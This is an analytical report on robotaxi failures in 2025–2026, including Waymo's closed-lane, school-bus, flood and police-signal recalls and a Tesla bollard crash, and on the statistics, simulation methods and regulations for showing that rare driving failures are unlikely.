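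California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. By 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway driving elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

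Waymo filed the new recall on 19 November. It covers cars with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

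A leading VLM shown a clear photograph of cones across a lane would very probably identify the lane as closed. Waymo's VLM may have done so too late, since a car at 105 km/h covers 29 metres every second. The planner may also have given the VLM's output too little weight, or the VLM may have been wrong. The validation layer would not necessarily have stopped these cars either, because it can reject the path as illegal only if the software has registered the lane as closed.

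### School buses, floods and police signals

Waymo has explained the school-bus failures in the most detail. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users.

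Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and, in Waymo's words, "reasoned that it should proceed". The software appears to have detected the bus correctly but made the wrong inference. Moving out of a bus's way is usually right, but not when the bus has stopped to let children cross.

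Waymo doesn't attribute the mistake to a language model, however, and "reasoned" may be only a loose description of what the software computed. The logged predictions would help identify the fault. If the software predicted that the bus would pull away, that prediction was wrong. If it predicted that the bus would stay and the car moved anyway, the fault was more likely in how the software chose an action.

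The incident that led NHTSA to investigate may have had a different cause. The car came from a side street on the right of the bus, drove in front of it near children getting off, and then turned left past the stop arm on the far side. The bus may have hidden the stop arm until the car was already turning, so a missed cue is also possible.

The school district in Austin documented 19 illegal passes of school buses. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Waymo says the behaviour it identified caused no collisions.

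The account of Waymo's flood recall is the only one that rules out a missed cue. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The software may have wrongly judged the water shallow enough, or it may have recognised that the road was probably impassable and slowed down when it should have stopped. Telling these apart would require knowing its estimate of the depth and why the planner didn't choose to stop.

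Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted the cars' operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These restrictions can protect passengers without improving the software's judgement of floodwater.

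A second recall in November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision occurred. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If both accounts are right, the car recognized the gesture at first and later stopped responding to it.

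The software may have lost the instruction when the officer went out of view, or it may have inferred that normal traffic rules applied again. The logs could distinguish these explanations if they show whether the instruction stayed in the system's memory during that time. A VLM that interprets single images would not be enough to prevent this kind of error, however well it interprets gestures. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

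During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the problem seems to have been too much caution. Maxwell (2026) recalls in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that large numbers of Waymos froze in place, and the same outlet had reported at the time that they were seeking remote confirmation from humans at junctions. If so, the cars had detected a problem and asked for help. That is reasonable for one car at a dark traffic light, but much less so for a whole fleet, because the cars all ask at once and block the roads while they wait. The times of the requests and replies would show whether the cars were waiting for staff. They might instead have misread the unlit signals, or read them correctly and still failed to plan a way through.

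### A Tesla crash without an explanation

In August 2026, a video showed a Tesla robotaxi in Austin turning right into a corner that bollards had closed off to protect pedestrians. The car sat for several seconds, then tried to drive out between two bollards and hit them. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* reports that the bollards had been there since at least February 2024.

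A car should hardly need a language model to avoid bollards, because one that can locate solid objects can avoid them without knowing what they are for. The software may have failed to detect the bollards during the turn, or detected them and miscalculated the gap. It may also have detected that the car was stuck and selected a bad way out. Carscoops gives no cause for the crash and nothing that links it to a language model. The fact that a human driver would have found the scene easy is not enough to make the crash a failure of common sense.

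Waymo has given at least a partial explanation for its recalls. The detector's output during the turn and the planned path before the car moved again would be a good start toward explaining what the Tesla did. Without them, the video is evidence that the system drove badly, but not of how it interpreted the scene.

### When a failure returns after a fix

The closed-lane failures returned after Waymo's June update improved how its software recognised and prioritised construction zones. This suggests that the update worked for some closures but did not give the system a general ability to recognise a closed lane. Cones, signs and barriers can close a lane in many arrangements, and engineers who fix the software for the arrangements they know about may miss others.

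The counts alone can't show whether the update made failures at closures less likely. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rates per day are similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet grew between the two recalls. If its cars passed far more closures in the autumn, the update could have greatly reduced the chance of failure at each one. To find out, investigators would need the number of closures the cars handled correctly before and after the update, broken down by layout and software version.

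The three entries on 9 November are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an update to "reduce exposure" may have worked mainly by keeping cars away from known closures. If so, the failure three days later shows that the update missed some closures, not that a new attempt to train the software on cones had failed.

For the school-bus fix, Waymo changed the software so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way, and finished installing the change on 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district had complained by the end of the year that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended".

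In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. The period after the fix was also much longer, so the count alone doesn't show whether incidents became less frequent. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the two months before the fix and 60 in the year after it. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 5. If all 60 had happened in the first four months, the rate over those months would have fallen only to 15.

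Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. A later change may have worked, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and fewer school buses run in the summer, when schools close.

If the software still passes stopped buses, the original explanation may have been correct but incomplete. A rule that gives school buses priority helps only when the software recognises that the rule applies, so it wouldn't help a car that can't detect the stop arm from a side street. Similarly, the higher priority Waymo gave to construction zones has no effect when the car hasn't recognised one.

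This bears on the developers' argument for language models, which is that general knowledge should cover situations missing from the driving data. Freeway construction is not rare, and a VLM has surely learned what cones mean from text and pictures. Either that knowledge didn't reliably influence the driving decisions, or it wasn't enough to interpret these layouts. A better test of a fix would use closures from other cities that the engineers hadn't seen while developing it.

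### How a safe average can hide a repeated failure

Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers repeats. In its December 2025 statement announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

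Both figures are Waymo's own, and the two news reports don't explain the method behind them. Such comparisons usually compare crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers. The results depend on what counts as a serious crash and on whether the humans drove on similar roads. Claims Journal reports that Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable. Outsiders can't easily check the whole calculation, because US federal rules don't require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel.

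However, even if Waymo's benchmark made human drivers look twice as dangerous as they are, the claimed reduction would still be 90%. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an outside review of individual crashes, suggests that other people cause many of them. In one case, a pickup truck fell off a bridge and didn't touch the Waymo. In another, where the fault was less clear, a teenager opened the door and got out at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot. Human drivers also have crashes that aren't their fault, so a fair comparison has to count such crashes the same way for Waymos and human drivers.

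A low crash rate is compatible with the recalls partly because none of the closed-lane entries led to a crash. Waymo's cars could have entered twice as many closed lanes without changing the 95% figure, if the additional entries had also happened not to lead to a crash.

Even if some entries into closed lanes did cause crashes, they might barely affect the overall crash rate. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 serious crashes and robotaxis have 5. Suppose also that the robotaxis enter 100 closed lanes over that distance, and that 1% of these entries cause a serious crash. Closed lanes then account for one of the five crashes. If human drivers never made this mistake, the robotaxis would be much worse than humans at handling closed lanes but still have 95% fewer serious crashes overall. Eliminating the mistake would only raise that to 96%.

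The chance that a passing car will drive into their work area matters more to a road crew than an average over all driving. The average also hides how the failures cluster. The 13 entries in the spring recall happened on three days, seven of them on one day in the Bay Area. Cars running the same software are more likely than human drivers, who differ in attention and experience, to make the same mistake one after another at a confusing layout. A crew might therefore have several robotaxis enter its work area in a day, even though the fleet rarely makes the mistake elsewhere.

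Before Waymo's December 2025 recall, its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. If Waymo's cars had encountered 200,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 100 of them, their rate would be one in 2,000, which might well be better than that of human drivers. NHTSA asked how many stopped buses each Waymo had encountered. With that number and a count of violations, Waymo's rate could be compared with that of human drivers.

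Changes to the operational design domain also affect the average crash rate. When Waymo stops driving on freeways or on roads likely to flood, its cars no longer encounter the situations that led to those recalls. This is a good way to prevent crashes, but a low crash rate on other roads can't show that the cars would now recognise a closed freeway lane.

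## How much driving it takes to bound a rare failure

Waymo's robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver, and they still entered closed freeway lanes. Those miles are good evidence about the average risk per mile but much weaker evidence about the risk in any one kind of rare scene.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has a probability *p* of failing on each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

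(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*pn*</sup>

If *p* were large, a long run without failures would take a lot of luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. At the largest value that remains, e<sup>−*pn*</sup> = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3:

95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of miles driven without a failure. After 300 such miles, the bound is one failure per 100 miles. The car may be much safer than that, but 300 miles is too little driving to show it. After one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3.

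### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. It counted each death as a failure and took the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the target. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

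The target has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but winter quarters tend to be safer than the year as a whole. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), from the National Safety Council, a non-profit that makes its own estimates, gives 1.12 for the first half of the year.

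Fleets have grown, though, and Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. In March it was adding over 4 million a week. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, 270 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. But Waymo's announcement combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show that nobody died. One death would raise the mileage needed for that bound to about 430 million, and two to about 570 million, whoever was at fault.

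The comparison also depends on which human drivers are the benchmark. The national rate covers motorcycles and rural roads, while Waymo's figure comes from five metropolitan areas. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that the human rate varies with many factors and that companies have an incentive to choose a rate that makes them look good.

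Even a safe fleet can easily fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing. If it were twice as safe, the chance would be 22%, and if it were ten times as safe, 74%. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years.

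On the same mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones objected that RAND's fleet of 100 cars was absurdly small. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns what developers can know before they put cars on the road in large numbers. A fleet big enough to collect the miles quickly also exposes many people to the risk being measured.

### Why one kind of scene is harder to bound

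Consider a scene that a car meets once in 10 million miles, perhaps a lane closed with an unusual arrangement of cones. In 200 million miles, a fleet meets it about 20 times. If the cars handle it correctly every time, the upper bound on their chance of failing is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 14%

(The rule of three gives 15% because it is slightly inaccurate for small samples.) A fleet with a perfect record over 200 million miles could still fail at one in seven of these closures. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 successes, or about 3 billion miles, which Waymo would need some 14 years to drive at its March pace.

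Combining scenes gives a much lower upper bound. If there are 1,000 equally rare kinds of scene, the fleet meets about 20,000 such scenes in all, and no failures in 20,000 gives an upper bound of 0.015%. But this bounds only the average failure rate over all 1,000 kinds. The cars could still have a failure rate of several per cent on the unusual closure while handling the other kinds perfectly.

The 20 meetings may also be less informative than they seem, because successes can cluster at one site, as Waymo's failures in the Bay Area did. If the 20 successes came from only five sites, and every car at a given site would have done the same thing, the successes would count as only five independent tests, and the upper bound would be 45%.

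### Repairing failures as they appear

Developers count failures and also repair the software after each one, so a long test should make the car safer. How much safer depends on how many kinds of failure there are.

Consider the same 1,000 kinds of scene, and suppose the car fails in 1% of its encounters with each. In 200 million miles, it has about 200 failures. Some kinds cause two or three of them, so the failures involve only about 180 kinds. Even if engineers then fix all 180 perfectly, the other 820 or so are as dangerous as before, and about 82% of the risk remains. The car now fails every 1.2 million miles instead of every million.

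In general, if each kind of failure occurs once in *m* miles, the share of the risk that remains after *n* miles of testing and repair is

e<sup>−*n* / *m*</sup>

Here *m* is a billion miles, so halving the risk takes about 700 million miles and removing 90% of it takes 2.3 billion.

Koopman (2018) made this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. One car has 100 possible surprises and the other has 100,000. The table shows both cars, with the example above placed between them.

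| Kinds of failure | Miles between failures of each kind | Risk left after 200 million miles | Risk left after 1 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 14% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 82% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 99.8% | 99% |

All three cars have the same failure rate when testing starts. Fixing the failures found over a billion miles makes the first car almost perfect but barely improves the last. Koopman calls the last case a heavy tail, in which each surprise is so rare that testers will probably never see it, but there are so many possible surprises that the car keeps encountering new ones.

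Nobody knows which row real driving resembles, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide. A company could get some idea from its own records by counting the kinds of failure that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate divides that count by the total number of failures. In the middle row, about 164 kinds appear once among the 200 failures, which gives the 82% that remains. But it is hard to decide what counts as a kind. An engineer who files every closed lane under one heading will find many repeats and conclude that the tail is short.

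The number of kinds matters less if many of them share a cause. If the 1,000 kinds came in groups of ten, and repairing one repaired its whole group, the car would be in the top row of the table. This is one argument for language models, since a model that understands what cones are for shouldn't need a separate repair for each layout. Waymo's experience with construction zones is discouraging, because its cars entered them again in the autumn, after its June update.

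Ordinary software shows the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, followed the repair of a military-style command and control program. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

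All these calculations assume that repairs work. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites reports that an attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses failed. He speculates that bad behaviour may be hard to train out of a system that learns to drive end to end. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair could do.

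### The limits found in 1993

RAND's result was not new to people who certify aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini had asked what a long run without failures should lead an observer to expect. For someone with no other information about a program, they derived

chance of a further time *t* without failure = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the failure-free time so far. If *t* equals *t*<sub>0</sub>, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it.

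Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA that year. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also considered whether fixing bugs along the way would shorten the testing. They extended the trend of improvement in six experimental programs until each was reliable enough, and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For a slower system that testers could run at 1,000 times its normal speed, it would still take 19 to 66 years.

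Average risk is easier to test for cars than for aircraft. At 25 mph, the death rate with human drivers is about one per 3.6 million hours, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability, and a large fleet can drive that many hours in months. But each of the 1,000 kinds of failure above happens once in a billion miles, or 40 million hours, which is in the range they considered beyond testing. Their 1993 limits therefore apply more to the individual kinds of failure than to a robotaxi's average risk.

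Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other evidence that could fill the gap:

- **A good track record.** If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far from one in a billion.
- **Independent versions.** Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second program helps much less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Comparing several language models has the same weakness.
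- **Proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings. Nobody has such a description of all the ways in which a road can be closed.
- **A safety margin.** Engineers can design a bridge for twice its expected load, but software usually has no equivalent of load. Fog comes close for a vision-language model, because visibility has a scale in metres. Unfamiliarity has no such scale.

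### Starting with some confidence

Developers already know something about whether a car works before they start testing it on public roads. Conservative Bayesian inference takes this knowledge into account without exaggerating it.

The 95% in the rule of three isn't the probability that the car is safe. It describes how often the test would catch a car that wasn't. Getting a probability that the car is safe requires a prior, and a complete prior would assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less: an engineering goal *ε*, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and a probability *θ* that the car already meets it. They then find the least favourable prior that fits those two numbers. After *n* miles without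 a failure, the probability that the true rate is no higher than some acceptable rate *p* is at least

*θ*e<sup>−*εn*</sup> / (*θ*e<sup>−*εn*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)e<sup>−*pn*</sup>)

In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that doesn't is only slightly worse than acceptable, where testing is least likely to expose it. The theorem also covers tests with some failures. Setting *p* to the current human rate and *ε* to a hundredth of it gives these requirements:

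| Confidence before testing that the car meets the goal | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Starting at 50% confidence, the required mileage is almost the same as RAND's. This fits Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who defended RAND's paper on the mailing list when Koopman called it dated and expected a Bayesian version to give much the same result. Starting at 90% cuts the mileage by three quarters, but most of the confidence then comes from whatever justified the 90%, and the driving adds only the last few percentage points.

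Zhao and colleagues suggest that this initial confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can check by conventional methods. Such a subsystem could reasonably provide it when the model invents a pedestrian, but much less so when the model draws a wrong inference, because even a flawless check of legality and collisions would allow the path past the burning vehicle. Engineers could also base a figure on the history of similar systems, but driving systems with language models have very little.

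The method adds little confidence when the car has met a given kind of scene so few times. Suppose engineers are 50% sure that the car fails at no more than one in 10,000 unusual closures, and they would accept a failure rate of one in 100. If the car then handles twenty such closures without failing, their guaranteed confidence that its failure rate is acceptable rises from 50% to 55%.

### What an update does to earlier miles

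Waymo's 270 million miles come from many versions of its software, but every calculation so far treats them as if they came from one. Koopman warns in his message that each update could invalidate the experience collected before it.

If a company released a new version every 20 million miles and counted only that version's miles, the rule of three would give a version with no deaths an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. Each version would encounter the unusual closure about twice, and handling it correctly both times would leave an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate at such closures.

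Discarding all the earlier miles after an update throws away useful evidence, since most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, but counting them all in full overstates the evidence that the new version is safe. If engineers are only 90% sure that an update introduced no dangerous fault, no amount of driving with the old version can make them 95% sure that the new one is as safe. They need miles with the new version, or a good reason to think that the change couldn't have affected safety. Zhao and colleagues have a version of their method for this, which treats the failure rates before and after a change as separate unknowns and uses what the assessor can justify about how they are related.

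The August 2025 release introduced the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall, so the millions of miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

Language models make this worse. Littlewood and Strigini trust gradual improvement only when each change is small and engineers understand how the parts affect one another. An engineer who edits a rule about cones can often work out what else uses that rule. But retraining a model on more pictures of cones can change millions of its internal numbers, which can also change how it responds to scenes unrelated to cones. Developers can replay old recordings through the new version, which is a good check on the recorded scenes but provides little evidence about others.

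Moving into a new city or back onto freeways also exposes the system to scenes that the earlier miles didn't include, even if the software stays the same.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Simulation can supply more miles, and it lets testers choose which situations to test. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the industrial safety assessor DNV, gives the example of one car following another. Nearly all combinations of speed and distance are harmless, so a random test mostly covers situations that couldn't lead to a crash. Making the car in front brake hard repeatedly would be more efficient, but the crash rate in the test would then be much higher than on the road.

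Importance sampling corrects for this. Let *P*(*x*) be how often situation *x* occurs in ordinary traffic and *Q*(*x*) how often it occurs in the test. Each failure counts with a weight of *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*), so that a situation the testers made 1,000 times more common counts for a thousandth as much:

estimated failure rate = (1 / *N*) × Σ<sub>i</sub> fail(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *P*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) / *Q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

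Here *N* is the number of tests, and fail(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the car fails in test *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the following car crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others. The true crash rate is one in 10 million, so random testing would need 100 million encounters to produce ten crashes. If the testers make the car in front brake hard half of the time, they need only 2,000 encounters, which is 50,000 times fewer. Each crash then gets a weight of 1/50,000, because hard braking is 50,000 times as common in the test as on the road. Ten crashes with that weight, divided by 2,000 encounters, give the true rate of one in 10 million.

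That example is unusually favourable because the testers knew in advance exactly what was dangerous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and Sinha tested a complete driving system in a highway scenario, using an adaptive method, which adjusts the test as it runs. It was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation. Each processor was 10 to 300 times faster than driving on real roads, so 100 processors would be 1,000 to 30,000 times faster. At those speeds, RAND's 11 billion miles would be feasible if the simulated miles were as good as real ones.

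The method can badly underestimate the crash rate when testers overlook a cause of crashes. Suppose the following car also crashes whenever it meets an odd scene that occurs in one in a million encounters. The true crash rate is then 11 times the estimate, but the 2,000 tests would almost certainly miss the scene and give the same estimate as before, with no sign of the error. Running the simulator for longer won't help if it can't produce the scene at all.

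### Whether simulation can reach hallucinations

Hard braking suits importance sampling because a few numbers, such as speed and distance, describe it, and recordings of traffic show how common each value is. Nobody has a list of what makes a driving model hallucinate. The trigger could be a shadow, a picture on the side of a van, or a combination of ordinary things, so testers don't know what to make more common. Even if they find a trigger by chance, they can't turn it into a failure rate, because they don't know *P*(*x*), how common it is in normal driving.

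An adaptive search could look for triggers automatically, but it works best when it can measure how close each test came to a failure. For example, if a following car stops half a metre short of the car ahead, the search can try similar conditions next. When a model writes "the lane is open", the text doesn't show how close it came to writing "closed". The search could track the probability the model gives to "closed" instead, but this won't help much if the model remains confident when it is wrong.

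Image quality also matters when testing a vision-language model, because it works from the images themselves rather than from a list of positions, as some planners do. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, hallucinated speed bumps and animals in the CARLA simulator, and it is hard to know whether it would have done so on a real road. If a model hallucinates in one of every 10,000 real scenes, and flaws in the simulated images cause a hallucination in one of every 1,000 simulated scenes, over 90% of the hallucinations in the simulator will be false alarms. Missing a real failure is more dangerous, and this may happen if the simulator draws every surface cleanly and leaves out the glare or dirt that would have misled the model.

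The most ambitious attempt to overcome these problems is the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated scenes instead of assembling them from ready-made objects. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and can generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar readings that match the camera images. Engineers can control it by changing how the simulated Waymo drives, by rearranging the road layout, signals and other road users, or by describing the scene they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

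This is an advance for scenes that no car has recorded. For the unusual closure that a fleet meets 20 times in 200 million miles, engineers could generate 3,000 versions with different cones, lighting and traffic. If the car handled them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall from 14% to 0.1%. But that bound would apply to real closures only if the generated ones were as varied and as misleading as those that road crews set up.

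The World Model learned what a closed lane looks like from videos, so it will tend to generate typical closed lanes, and a driving model that has learned similar patterns will tend to recognise them. The layouts that cause trouble are the unusual ones. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but not to be enough, because the generator is statistical. Engineers can request stranger scenes, but they have to think of them first, which was Koopman's objection to simulation in 2018. Generating scenes at random would avoid that problem and reveal failures, but it wouldn't show how common they are, because a scene's frequency in the output needn't match its frequency on the road.

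Scoring the tests is also hard. When engineers place each road user, software can check for a collision or an invented pedestrian, but somebody has to judge whether an inference was right. If the prompt specifies a police officer holding back traffic, but the generated officer's arm is at an ambiguous angle, a car that drives on may have misread the gesture or read the image correctly.

Waymo calls the images hyper-realistic, but its announcement gives no measurements of whether the driving software behaves the same way in generated scenes as in real ones. Its cars also drive billions of miles in simulation, but they still entered closed lanes in 2026. Waymo could test the simulator fairly directly, because the World Model can convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with both camera and lidar data. It could convert the camera recordings of the closed-lane entries and run the same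 software version on the result. If the simulated cars stayed out of the lanes, the simulator would be missing whatever had misled the real ones.

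## How a safety argument can handle wrong inferences

Neither road miles nor simulation can show directly that a car will rarely misread an unusual lane closure, but a developer can support that claim by splitting the failure into steps that happen often enough to test. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. It has a main claim, reasoning that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of those. The developer has to specify the highest acceptable failure rate in the main claim.

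### What counts as safe enough

Robotaxi companies such as Waymo mostly compare themselves with human drivers as a group. The UN and the UK use a stricter benchmark, a careful and competent driver. UN rules also require a system to be free from unreasonable risk, so the manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that the remaining danger is tolerable.

Suppose a robotaxi drives into an empty closed lane and leaves it without a crash. The company's crash rate doesn't change, but a careful and competent driver wouldn't have entered the lane, so by that standard the car has failed. Whether the risk was unreasonable depends on how often the cars do this and how likely they are to meet a road crew.

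The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is a consultation on the principles for authorising self-driving cars in Great Britain. It recalls that the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault
- safer than the average driver

Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The department proposes the careful and competent driver as the standard, which it considers higher than the average driver because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Its draft principles cover temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and instructions from emergency services. Both of Waymo's November recalls would fall under these principles.

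The department decided against a numerical safety target. British trials are too small to show whether cars meet one, crash rates vary between roads, and the figures would arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. It wants to assess behaviour instead, and expects a fleet that behaves like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as they are. Driving tests for people rely on similar reasoning, which works because a learner who understands one lane closure will usually understand the next. A language model may handle many closures and misread the next, so a good demonstration is weaker evidence about a car that relies on one than about a person.

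### Where the rules stand

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. Under a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

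Manufacturers will need a safety case, an audited safety management system, credible tests and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel UN text, notes that the text sets no numerical performance requirements. The text requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A car that enters an empty closed lane meets that requirement but arguably fails another, to detect and respond to relevant objects and events.

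Manufacturers will also have some freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let them use a model of a reference driver, a set of behaviours, or both, if they explain their approach. Two companies could therefore judge the same mistake differently.

The UK consultation closed in September. The government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association. It expects the full framework by late that year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

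The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards must be specific and objective, so "careful and competent" would not qualify as one. The Trump administration is working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises regulatory documents, lists safety cases, work zones and remote assistance among the possible chapters of the new guidance.

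### Failures without a broken part

Older car-safety standards deal mainly with malfunctions. ISO 26262, for example, covers hazards from faulty electronics and software, such as a sensor that stops working, but a model can misread cones even when nothing has malfunctioned.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which arise when a system works as built but its design isn't good enough for the situation. It requires developers to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose the weakness. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set and justified.

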